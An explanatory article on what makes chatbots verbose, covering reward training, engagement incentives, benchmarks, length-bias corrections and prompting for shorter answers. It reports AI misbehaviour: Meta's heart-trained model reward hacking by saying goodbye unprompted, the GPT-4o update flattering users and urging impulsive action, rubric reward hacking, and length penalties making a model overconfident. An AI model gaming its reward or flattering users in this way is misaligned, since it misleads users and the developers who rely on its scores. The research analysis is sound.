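*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed account by Meta researchers of training on live reactions. They used the "Love" reaction, a heart that people can add by pressing and holding one of the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. When the heart ratio on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up ratings was 5%. These are correlations, and someone who already likes the chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

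Han and colleagues then collected a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a small Llama model to predict from the conversation whether an answer would get one. An answer without a heart counted as a negative example, although most people who like an answer probably don't react to it. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted scores still had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates in live tests.

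Han and colleagues then used these predictions as a reward. They trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, based on expert annotators' judgements, and also rewarded two of them for predicted hearts. They randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Change in answer length | Answers containing "bye" |
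|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | +1% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | −2% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, or 28 more for every 100,000 answers. The moderate version's gain of 9.7% is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one person may send many.

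Answer length barely changed. Because training can magnify a small bias in the reward toward longer or shorter answers, Han and colleagues had made sure beforehand that predicted hearts were only weakly related to length. Their result shows that a company that takes this precaution can raise live approval without lengthening answers, but not what would have happened without it. The baseline had also learned from annotators' preferences, so the comparison wouldn't reveal whether those preferences had already made its answers longer.

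The answers changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and gaining exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. They are therefore a narrow measure of approval, since a programmer may be very pleased with a one-line git command without wanting to give the answer a heart.

As a side effect of the training, the model learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes when nobody was leaving. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get one. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, the aggressive version answered a series of nonsense messages with repeated goodbyes. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed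 to measure.

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the baseline. Training for approval thus made the model more likely to close conversations. Han and colleagues didn't report the number of turns, so it's unclear whether the conversations were shorter.

To train for longer conversations, a company would need a different signal, such as whether the user sends another message. Han and colleagues list this and whether the user returns the next day as possible signals, and they name retention and engagement as goals for future work. They warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model, presumably because whether someone comes back next week depends on much more than one answer.

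### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, it said that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The thumbs ratings were one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI didn't report a test that removed only them.

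Live approval also misled OpenAI into releasing the update. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI doesn't mention answer length in either account. A flattering answer can be as short as "Brilliant plan, go for it", so more flattery doesn't have to mean more words. The episode is good evidence that live ratings can contribute to an unwanted change in a model's manner. Whether they also lengthen answers depends on whether people click thumbs-up more often on long ones, and neither account gives figures on that.

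OpenAI had not asked for this behaviour. Its *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how its models should behave. The version dated two weeks before the update compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant". According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, such a gap between intended and actual behaviour can arise when a model exploits quirks in the people who evaluate its answers instead of improving the answers. A preference for length could be one of those quirks.

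### Longer answers and longer conversations

Longer answers don't necessarily mean more engagement, although the common explanation for long answers tends to rest on that assumption. A chatbot can hold someone's attention for ten minutes with one very long answer or with ten short ones. In one small study, conversations were shortest with the assistant that gave the longest answers.

In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 three sets of instructions. One made it energetic and sociable, one made it structured and careful, and the third was neutral. Twenty-six people each planned a trip to Turkey, chose a smartphone and checked claims about a detox diet, using a different version of the assistant for each task.

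The assistants that gave shorter answers averaged more turns per conversation. The sociable assistant averaged 146 words per answer and 4.19 turns per conversation, the neutral one 115 words and 4.31 turns, and the careful one 90 words and 4.85 turns. If each turn contained one answer, people read roughly 610 words per conversation from the sociable assistant, 500 from the neutral one and 440 from the careful one.

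A long answer may leave the user with less to ask. In a pilot study, Abukar and colleagues found that overly complete answers could finish the task in a single exchange, so they told all three assistants to keep their early answers concise. This probably narrowed the differences in length.

But the assistants differed in more than length, and the careful one may have needed more turns because it asked questions. One participant, shopping for a phone, complained that it "kept asking me questions when I wanted some quick recommendations". The turn counts are also plain averages over 78 conversations, which Abukar and colleagues present as descriptive, so the gap of two-thirds of a turn could be due to chance. The study is a counterexample to the assumption that longer answers always go with longer conversations, but it's too small to establish the opposite rule.

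Participants did not always welcome extra turns. They liked follow-up questions that moved their travel plans along, but some found them tiresome when choosing a phone. Abukar and colleagues note that a longer conversation can mean someone is enjoying working out what they want or struggling to get it. A company that counted only turns would treat both as engagement.

### How waiting affects votes and follow-up questions

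Long answers take longer to write, and the wait itself has effects. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied these effects in *Worth the Wait?*, using compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. To save money, the site began storing answers to repeated questions in March 2026. It chose at random whether to show a visitor a new answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or a stored one, which usually appeared in well under a second.

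Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that visitors had voted on both when the text appeared gradually and when it appeared all at once. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually, but only 29% when they appeared all at once. Visitors also called the instant versions less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, although the words were identical. People may credit an answer with more effort when they can watch the model write it, or they may find gradual text easier to follow. The study can't separate these explanations, but it shows that votes can depend on how a text appears as well as what it says.

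Chen and colleagues found no detectable voting advantage for answers that took longer to appear. They compared new answers of similar length from the same model, some of which were slower because the model's provider was busy. However, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival was about 14 percentage points more likely to win, though longer answers may also have contained more useful material.

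Slow answers did reduce engagement. In 324,029 conversations on the French site, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of conversations. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from the WildChat collection, where people used a single chatbot for their own purposes. These users were less likely to send another message after a slow reply, and the effect was clearer later in a conversation than after the first reply.

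Different factors affected approval and engagement. Showing an answer all at once reduced the votes it received but made no detectable difference to whether visitors asked another question. A longer wait made visitors less likely to ask another question but had no clear effect on their votes.

This creates a possible conflict for a company that wants both. In the WildChat data, a reply twice as long took roughly 50% longer to arrive, so longer replies might win approval but drive some people away by making them wait. But Chen and colleagues measured the effect of waiting among answers of similar length, so their results don't show how length itself affects whether people continue. They also point out that people may stop because the chatbot has answered their question, in which case a shorter conversation is a success.

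### Advertising, closing offers and the cost of text

Some users suspect that companies make answers long, or end them with offers such as "Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?", to keep people on the site. This became more plausible in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI lets advertisers pay by the view or by the click, and a longer conversation could bring more of both.

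OpenAI promised at the time not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that this pledge looks harder to keep than the company's other pledges. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* cites the behavior of other technology companies as grounds for distrust. It points to a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that Facebook had continued to allow fraudulent and harmful advertising after learning of the damage.

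These arguments are good reasons to watch what OpenAI does, but they concern its incentives and don't show how it trains its models. Advertising is also a poor explanation for long answers. Preference training doubled the length of open models' answers in non-commercial experiments, and chatbots were wordy well before the advertisements were announced.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said it watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a form of engagement, but they don't obviously favour long answers. A programmer who gets the right git command in one line may leave at once and come back tomorrow because the answer was quick and correct.

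OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Under that wording, OpenAI could still regard a long conversation as good for the user. The company also acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its published rules, as the GPT-4o update did, so a model may not follow the commitment even if OpenAI is sincere about it.

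These commitments apply only to OpenAI, and other developers may have different policies. The Meta researchers are interested in training for retention and engagement, but a research paper's plans for future work aren't company policy.

Companies also have a reason to keep answers short, because every token takes computing time to generate. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described subscriptions as its long-term priority, with the Plus plan at $20 a month. A subscriber who gets 400-word answers instead of 200-word ones pays the same fee, while OpenAI generates twice as much text. The incentive is different when software developers pay by the token, because longer answers bring in more money but also cost more to produce. The French website's decision to store answers shows that the cost of generating text can influence how a chatbot service works.

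Closing offers fit the engagement theory better than long answers do, because an offer takes only a dozen words and invites another turn. But an offer can also help keep an answer short. A chatbot could give the one-line command for undoing a commit, then ask whether the programmer has already shared the commit. That question could replace a long passage on `git revert` that most people asking wouldn't need. An offer to turn the one-line command into a checklist would be harder to defend.

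Closing offers can also become common without anyone intending to prolong conversations. The ideal answers used in training may include them because they seem polite, or annotators may rate them as helpful. A company that compares usage in A/B tests might also favour a version that makes more offers without knowing why people used it more. Approval can also have the opposite effect, as in the test with hearts, which roughly halved the number of follow-up questions.

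We can't tell from the offers alone which of these causes is responsible. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company, for example a training reward that counted turns, or a decision to release one version because people spent more time with it. An experiment could at least show whether the offers help. The company would give one group of users a model that makes closing offers and another group the same model without them, then compare how many people in each group finished their task and how many kept talking.

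## When models keep over-answering

A model that answers one question in a single word may add several paragraphs to the next, even though the same training produced both answers. The difference depends partly on the request and on the model's confidence in its answer. The rest depends on how developers correct the bias toward length, and on whether the tests they use to compare models reward long answers again.

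### Requests that need very little

YapBench, a test by Borisov and colleagues, has three categories of request. Sixty are inputs with nothing definite to answer, such as "42", "ok" or a row of smiley faces. The best reply to these is a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for one line of code or a command.

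An answer's excess is the number of characters it has beyond the minimal sufficient answer. The minimal answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", which is one character long, so a 147-character answer that adds the Fahrenheit equivalent and the effect of impurities has an excess of 146. Borisov and colleagues scored each model by taking its median excess in each of three categories and averaging the medians, so that a few very long answers couldn't dominate the score.

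The scores of the 76 models ranged from 22.7 to 1,427. The table gives the median excess, in characters, for some of them.

| Model | Overall | Unclear inputs | Single facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Grok 4 | 126.3 | 129 | 248 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
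| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest score. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it replied "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added the planet's diameter and other facts. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores.

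Stronger models aren't consistently terser or wordier than weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 333, but GPT-4.1 scored 168 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini only 76. A model can also be brief in one category and wordy in another. GPT-5 added almost nothing when asked for a single fact but added a few sentences when the input was unclear, while Grok 4 over-answered most on factual questions.

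Over-answering is easiest to see when the input is unclear, because the model has nothing to elaborate on. In response to the message "42", Gemini 3 Flash listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the code for an asterisk. When the message was "1", DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning described the message as ambiguous and included the option of asking what the user meant. The model then chose to give facts about the number one, citing its instructions to be helpful.

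Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, because nearly any current model can answer these questions. They also sent the requests through a developer interface with no standing instructions, so chat products built on these models may behave differently.

### Harder requests and newer models

Newer models also write more than experts do on difficult questions. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested models on finding legal sources and writing an answer from them, and compared the results with experts' reference answers, which averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, and only GPT-5.4-mini, at about 350, wrote less than the experts. Most of the extra text was structure and exposition. The models went through every element of a statute, including undisputed ones, while the experts stated the result and the supporting authorities.

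Models that wrote longer answers were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy, and its answers were among the shortest, averaging about 990 words. So the extra length may not be what makes stronger models more accurate. The experts' 536 words are also a strict standard, because some of the background could be useful to a reader who isn't a lawyer.

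*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a much steeper trend than the one in YapBench. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the average output of models without a separate reasoning stage has grown about 2.2-fold a year on benchmark questions. Both results can be true, because a model can gain accuracy on a hard test question by writing out its working, but has nothing to work out when someone asks for the capital of Australia.

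Training for hard problems can still affect ordinary answers. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral describes adding examples of long step-by-step reasoning to the training data of its chat models. The models did better on science and maths tests as Mistral added more of these examples, but they also began to reflect excessively and backtrack in their answers, which Mistral considered unnatural for a general chatbot. Some wordiness may therefore come from training for accuracy and have little to do with whether people like long answers.

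### When the model is unsure

A model may also write more because it is uncertain of the answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) named this "verbosity compensation" and compared it to how people hesitate when they are unsure. They defined it as giving an answer that could be shorter without losing information, despite an instruction to be concise.

In the study, 14 models answered 2,359 questions from five datasets, all with correct answers of at most three words. The models were instructed to answer "as concisely as possible", in a single phrase if possible. Any answer of more than three tokens counted as verbose. The verbose answers repeated the question, listed several possibilities, stayed vague, or added detail or formatting. For example, when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, one model replied "It is very large".

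Every model gave some verbose answers on every dataset. Llama 3 70B did so least often, in 13.6% of cases on average. GPT-4o averaged 29.4%, with a rate of 50.4% on questions about books and film scripts.

Verbose answers were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained, which gives longer answers an advantage. Concise answers still scored 12 percentage points higher on average. Exceptions included Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose answers scored nine points higher than its concise ones on one dataset.

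The researchers also estimated the uncertainty of four of the models and found that it rose with answer length. They explain this by looking at the first token. When a model is sure of an answer, a token that carries the answer, such as the first digit of a number, is much more probable than the alternatives. When the model is unsure, the probability is spread over many tokens, and a safe opening, such as a word from the question, may be the most probable. A sentence that opens this way can't end after one word, so the answer gets longer.

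Hard questions could produce the same pattern if they make a model both wordier and more often wrong. The study's threshold for verbosity was also only three tokens, so "Pistacia has more species" counted as verbose. This makes the study weak evidence about why a chatbot writes 300 words.

Even so, verbosity can be a useful warning sign. Zhang and colleagues built a system that asks a weak model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the answer is verbose. With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, only 16.2% of the final answers were verbose, fewer than with GPT-4o alone, because a final answer could be verbose only if both models had given verbose ones.

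Teja and colleagues propose a similar use for questions about pictures. If a model writes more when given a picture in pieces than when given it whole, they take this as a sign that the model lacks evidence and suggest giving it the whole picture.

Uncertainty can't explain most of the excess length in YapBench, though. A model that writes five lines about Jupiter when asked which planet is the largest isn't uncertain about the answer.

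### Removing length bias from the reward

Developers can try to remove length bias before the chat model learns it. They can balance the preference data, as Singhal and colleagues did, or change the reward model. ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model two outputs and trains one to correlate with length and the other not to. The chat model then trains only on the second output, which is meant to measure quality.

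Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that both methods can remove too much. They trained reward models on the WebGPT comparisons and divided the test pairs by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. They called one group "length-sensitive", meaning that people wanted a fuller answer, and give the example of a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old. They called the other group "length-neutral", and their example is a question about what makes garlic spicy.

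| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs | Average answer length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Both corrections sharply reduced errors on length-neutral pairs but more than doubled errors on length-sensitive pairs, and overall accuracy fell. Before reinforcement learning, the chat model's answers had an average length of 198. After reinforcement learning with balanced data, they were much shorter. As judge, GPT-4o chose the ordinary model's answers over these shorter ones in 45% of comparisons and the shorter ones in 25%.

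The adaptive method in the last row is Bu and colleagues' own. It keeps both outputs and adds a third part that reads the request and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality + (weight for this request × length reward)

This was the only correction that raised overall accuracy. GPT-4o also preferred the resulting chat model to the ordinary one, by 37% to 28%.

The names of the two groups can mislead, because the division is based on the answers people chose, not on a separate judgement of what each question needed. A pair could count as length-sensitive even if someone picked the longer answer because it was correct. Any method that makes a reward model rely less on length will also tend to lose accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won. The fall in overall accuracy is therefore better evidence of harm than the errors in either group.

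Developers can isolate length more directly with counterfactual pairs. They have a model rewrite an answer at greater length with the same content, then train the reward model not to prefer either version. Such rewrites can also test for bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used them on school maths problems, asking for solutions at least two or three times as long with the same final answer. It then tested five reward models on choosing between correct and incorrect solutions.

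*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a simple formula for the bias:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

By this measure, the oldest type of reward model in the maths test, based on DeBERTa, had a bias of +34 points. It chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The four newer models were biased towards concise solutions. One based on Llama, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 56.2% when the correct solution was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise, a bias of −25 points.

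Correcting for length raised the Llama-based model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions to 75.5% without lowering its accuracy on concise ones. The same correction left DeBERTa's accuracy at about 46% on both kinds of solution, slightly worse than guessing, because the model had no useful signal other than length.

A reward model that scores short maths solutions higher may still score long answers higher in open-ended chat. Penalising length on every task would then improve the chat answers but make the maths solutions worse.

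Developers can also calibrate a reward model after training by estimating how reward rises with length across many answers, then subtracting that trend. Lamparth and colleagues tested a 2025 version of this method on five reward models. On a set of general requests, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when the researchers compared only answers to the same request, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one.

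As a simplified example, suppose answers to git questions average 100 words and a reward of 1, while answers to essay questions average 600 words and a reward of 2. Within each kind of question, length doesn't affect the reward. Across all the answers, reward rises by 0.2 per 100 words, so the calibration deducts that amount. A 700-word essay answer now scores 0.4 less than an equally good 500-word one. The calibration has removed the overall trend but given the reward model a new bias toward short answers.

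Answers can also grow longer when a written rubric replaces the learned reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers satisfied more of the rubric items that require something to be present, such as a mention of a side effect, but length had essentially no relationship with items that require something to be absent. A rubric made mostly of things to include may therefore encourage long answers, although the paper doesn't establish that this caused the growth. The longer answers also contained more claims, which gave them more opportunities for error.

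### When one bias replaces another

A correction can shorten answers but make them worse in another way. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The features that a reward model wrongly counts as quality tend to occur together, so when training stops rewarding one of them, the chat model can raise its reward through another.

In their main experiment, described earlier, training deducted reward for every token a small Llama model wrote. They set the deduction to 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran the training four times at each setting. As the deduction rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but the share of open-ended factual questions it answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. The chance that a correct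 answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a penalty on length discourages hedging. "Probably Canberra, though I'm not certain" uses more tokens than "Canberra", and reward models tend to score the unhedged version as more confident. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. The model may also have lost room to recall related facts before answering, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

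Penalising length could also make models more sycophantic, because telling someone they are wrong usually calls for an explanation. The researchers examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the Llama experiment, however, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

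Developers can easily miss such a substitution. They usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but the chat model then learns to write new answers that may be unlike any in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score based only on the fixed collection can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. Their proof constructs four starting models that are trained with the same corrected reward. The reward model's results on the fixed collection are identical in all four cases, but training produces a different outcome in each: a clean success, a success with side effects, a substitution, and an overcorrection.

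The remedy is to examine the answers the chat model writes after training, or at least the ones the reward model picks from a batch of new answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length and correctness.

None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, counting the researchers' own tests. Twelve others improved quality but were published without the data on side effects needed to judge them, and the remaining 13 were published without any measure of the quality of the trained model's answers. Some of these methods may work well, but their published results can't show it. The direct demonstration of a substitution used one small model and a fairly blunt penalty, so larger models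 and gentler corrections may fare better.

### Judges and public rankings

Developers who remove length bias from training can bring it back when they choose which version of a model to release. They often use a language model to judge the versions, and many of these judges rate longer answers higher.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters in several languages. When people called two answers a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. This is close to a pure test of length bias, because the raters had found no difference in quality. GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers was 11.3 percentage points stronger than people's, while Phi-4-mini's was 2 points weaker. A judge that matched people exactly could still favour longer answers, since people often do. In Hindi, raters chose the longer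 answer as more relevant in 85.6% of comparisons.

The bias also depends on what the extra words contain. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers in which one answer was either padded with filler or cut short. Three judges preferred the padded answers, Claude leaned toward the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. But when one answer was cut short, all five usually chose the longer, complete one. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues also found, through controlled experiments, that length affects a judge's choices through the amount of information in an answer, separately from qualities such as correctness.

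Length-controlled scoring is meant to remove this advantage. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, has GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. A statistical model then estimates how much the difference in length affected the judge's choices, and predicts how often the tested model would have won if the lengths had been equal. Borisov and colleagues note that the adjusted win rates are harder to raise with longer answers and agree better with rankings based on human votes. In April 2026, AlpacaEval's leaderboard still listed a GPT-4 preview version from November 2023 as both judge and baseline, so the test is now a dated standard for new models.

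The best-known ranking based on human votes is the Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, introduced "style control". Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes:

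P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × d)

d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ is the effect of length, which the site estimates from the votes. Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens matter when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but hardly at all when they have 500 and 520.

Suppose two models are equally strong and γ is 1. If one writes 400 tokens and the other 200, d is one-third, and the wordier model wins about 58% of the votes. The ordinary formula would count the extra wins as strength, but style control attributes them to length.

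Style control changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than headings, bold text or lists. But Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that the votes are observational. Showing the working in an answer to a maths question may make the answer both longer and more likely to be right, so style control could remove some of the credit for correct answers.

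The right correction also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in August 2025 the site stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. The log, which runs to late October 2026, lists no such reversal for ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases in votes cast partway through a conversation. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another public ranking, which adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

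These corrections stop a model from gaining rank just by writing more, but they don't penalize unnecessary length. If a model gives 300-word answers where 50 words would do, a length-controlled ranking gives its developer little reason to change it. A test such as YapBench gives the developer a reason, because every unnecessary character counts against the model.

### When excess length shrinks

Excess length fell quickly across versions of the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.AI. GLM-4.5 had the worst YapBench score, at 1,427 characters. GLM-4.6 scored 931, and GLM-4.7 scored only 66, the fourth-best result. On one-line coding requests, the median excess dropped from 2,096 characters to two. Borisov and colleagues don't identify the cause, but such a large drop between versions suggests that the excess came from how the company trained or configured its models, rather than being a necessary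 result of making them more capable.

Turning on a model's reasoning is a less dependable remedy. It cut DeepSeek-V3.2's visible excess from 426 characters to 215 but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800. It made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5.

Shorter answers are most likely to stay good when the training reward adjusts how it treats length for each request, as in Bu and colleagues' adaptive method, or controls length without a flat deduction per token. The length-controlled training of Qwen3 described earlier improved the judge's scores while keeping answers at about their original length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* argues for starting earlier, by choosing concise training examples, so that a developer does this work once and uses less compute on every later answer.

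Developers can also intervene while the model is writing. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes MinimalLM, a system that ends answers early without changing the model's weights. Its designers argue that an instruction to be brief only partly controls the final length. MinimalLM therefore determines when to stop but can do so only at certain points, to avoid leaving an answer visibly unfinished. The designers examined 5,940 responses from three models for length, quality and structural completeness. But an answer can end neatly and still lack something the user needs, such as the warning that should follow `git reset --hard HEAD~1`.

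## How users can get shorter answers, and what brevity costs

Users can change the text that a model reads before it answers, though they don't decide how a company trains it. The best-tested way to get a shorter answer is to ask for a specific length. Good evidence also supports giving all the requirements at once and restarting a chat that has gone wrong, though most of it concerns the quality of answers, not their length. The other methods are based on small tests or on reasoning about how models use their context.

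### State a length and a purpose

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They asked each question five times at each word limit, which ranged from 50 to 1,000 words, and five times with no limit. The table gives average lengths in words.

| Word limit | All eight models | Shortest average (Grok 4) | Longest average |
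|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 36 | 49 |
| 100 | 87 | 63 | 96 |
| 150 | 126 | 88 | 142 |
| 200 | 162 | 107 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 576 | 280 | 881 |
| None | 347 | 181 | 441 |

Every model's average answer was shorter than every word limit, although single answers may have run over. A limit of 100 words cut the average answer by three-quarters. Grok 4 used only about half of a 200-word limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 used nearly all of it.

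With a limit of 1,000 words, by contrast, every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as it did with no limit, so the number seems to have acted partly as a target. Someone who adds "no more than 1,000 words" as a precaution may get a longer answer than someone who says nothing about length. The limit should be close to the length the user wants.

Models are much worse at hitting an exact count. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 100 short requests to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models got the count right 49.5% of the time and were usually close, with an average error of 0.71 words. When the researchers asked six of these models for any length from 8 to 12 words, which allows five correct lengths instead of one, 89.4% of the answers complied.

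The wording of the instruction also mattered. In a comparison of nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" worked 54.9% of the time. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" means the same but puts the number last, and it worked 36.7% of the time. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" worked 33.8% of the time. Users may therefore get closer to the length they want by putting the number early and saying what the model should do rather than what it should avoid. This may not apply to other kinds of instruction, because an "avoid" wording worked best when Zhan and colleagues asked for data in a strict format. The answers requested in the word-count test were also very short, so wording may matter less for a limit of 150 words.

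Maximums also work better than exact counts at very high word counts. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that at 16,384 and 32,768 words, nearly all models did well with "at most" instructions and none did well with "equal to" instructions. But a maximum that high is easy to meet, since a model can do so by writing very little.

Users who find word counts awkward can limit the number of sentences or paragraphs instead. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists this among the wordings that control length. It also recommends combining phrases such as "short and to the point" with a length target. "Be concise" alone doesn't specify a length, and models in the verbosity compensation study often wrote too much despite such an instruction.

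Stating a purpose along with a length limit can help the model choose what to keep, because the limit alone doesn't specify that. For example, "I need one line for a slide" and "I have to decide today whether to see a doctor" call for different content even at the same length.

### One request, rewritten

The 300-word answer about undoing a commit covered several situations because the programmer hadn't said which one applied. If the programmer adds "be concise", the model may shorten each explanation, but it still has no information about which ones to leave out. It might write 100 words that cover every situation too briefly, or give one command that may not fit the programmer's situation.

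A more precise request would be: "How do I undo my last commit? I haven't pushed it, and I want to keep my changes. In under 40 words, give me the command and one sentence on what it does. Don't offer more help." A good answer would give `git reset --soft HEAD~1` and explain, in about 20 words total, that it removes the commit but keeps its changes ready to commit again.

The details about the situation probably shorten the answer more than the word limit does. If nobody else has the commit, the answer doesn't need to explain `git revert`. If the programmer wants to keep the changes, it doesn't need to mention the hard reset. Given the 40-word limit without these details, the model would have to guess which command was safe, with little room for a warning. This suggests that a clear purpose makes a tight limit safer, though the experiments on word limits didn't test the effect of adding a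 purpose.

### Give all the requirements at once

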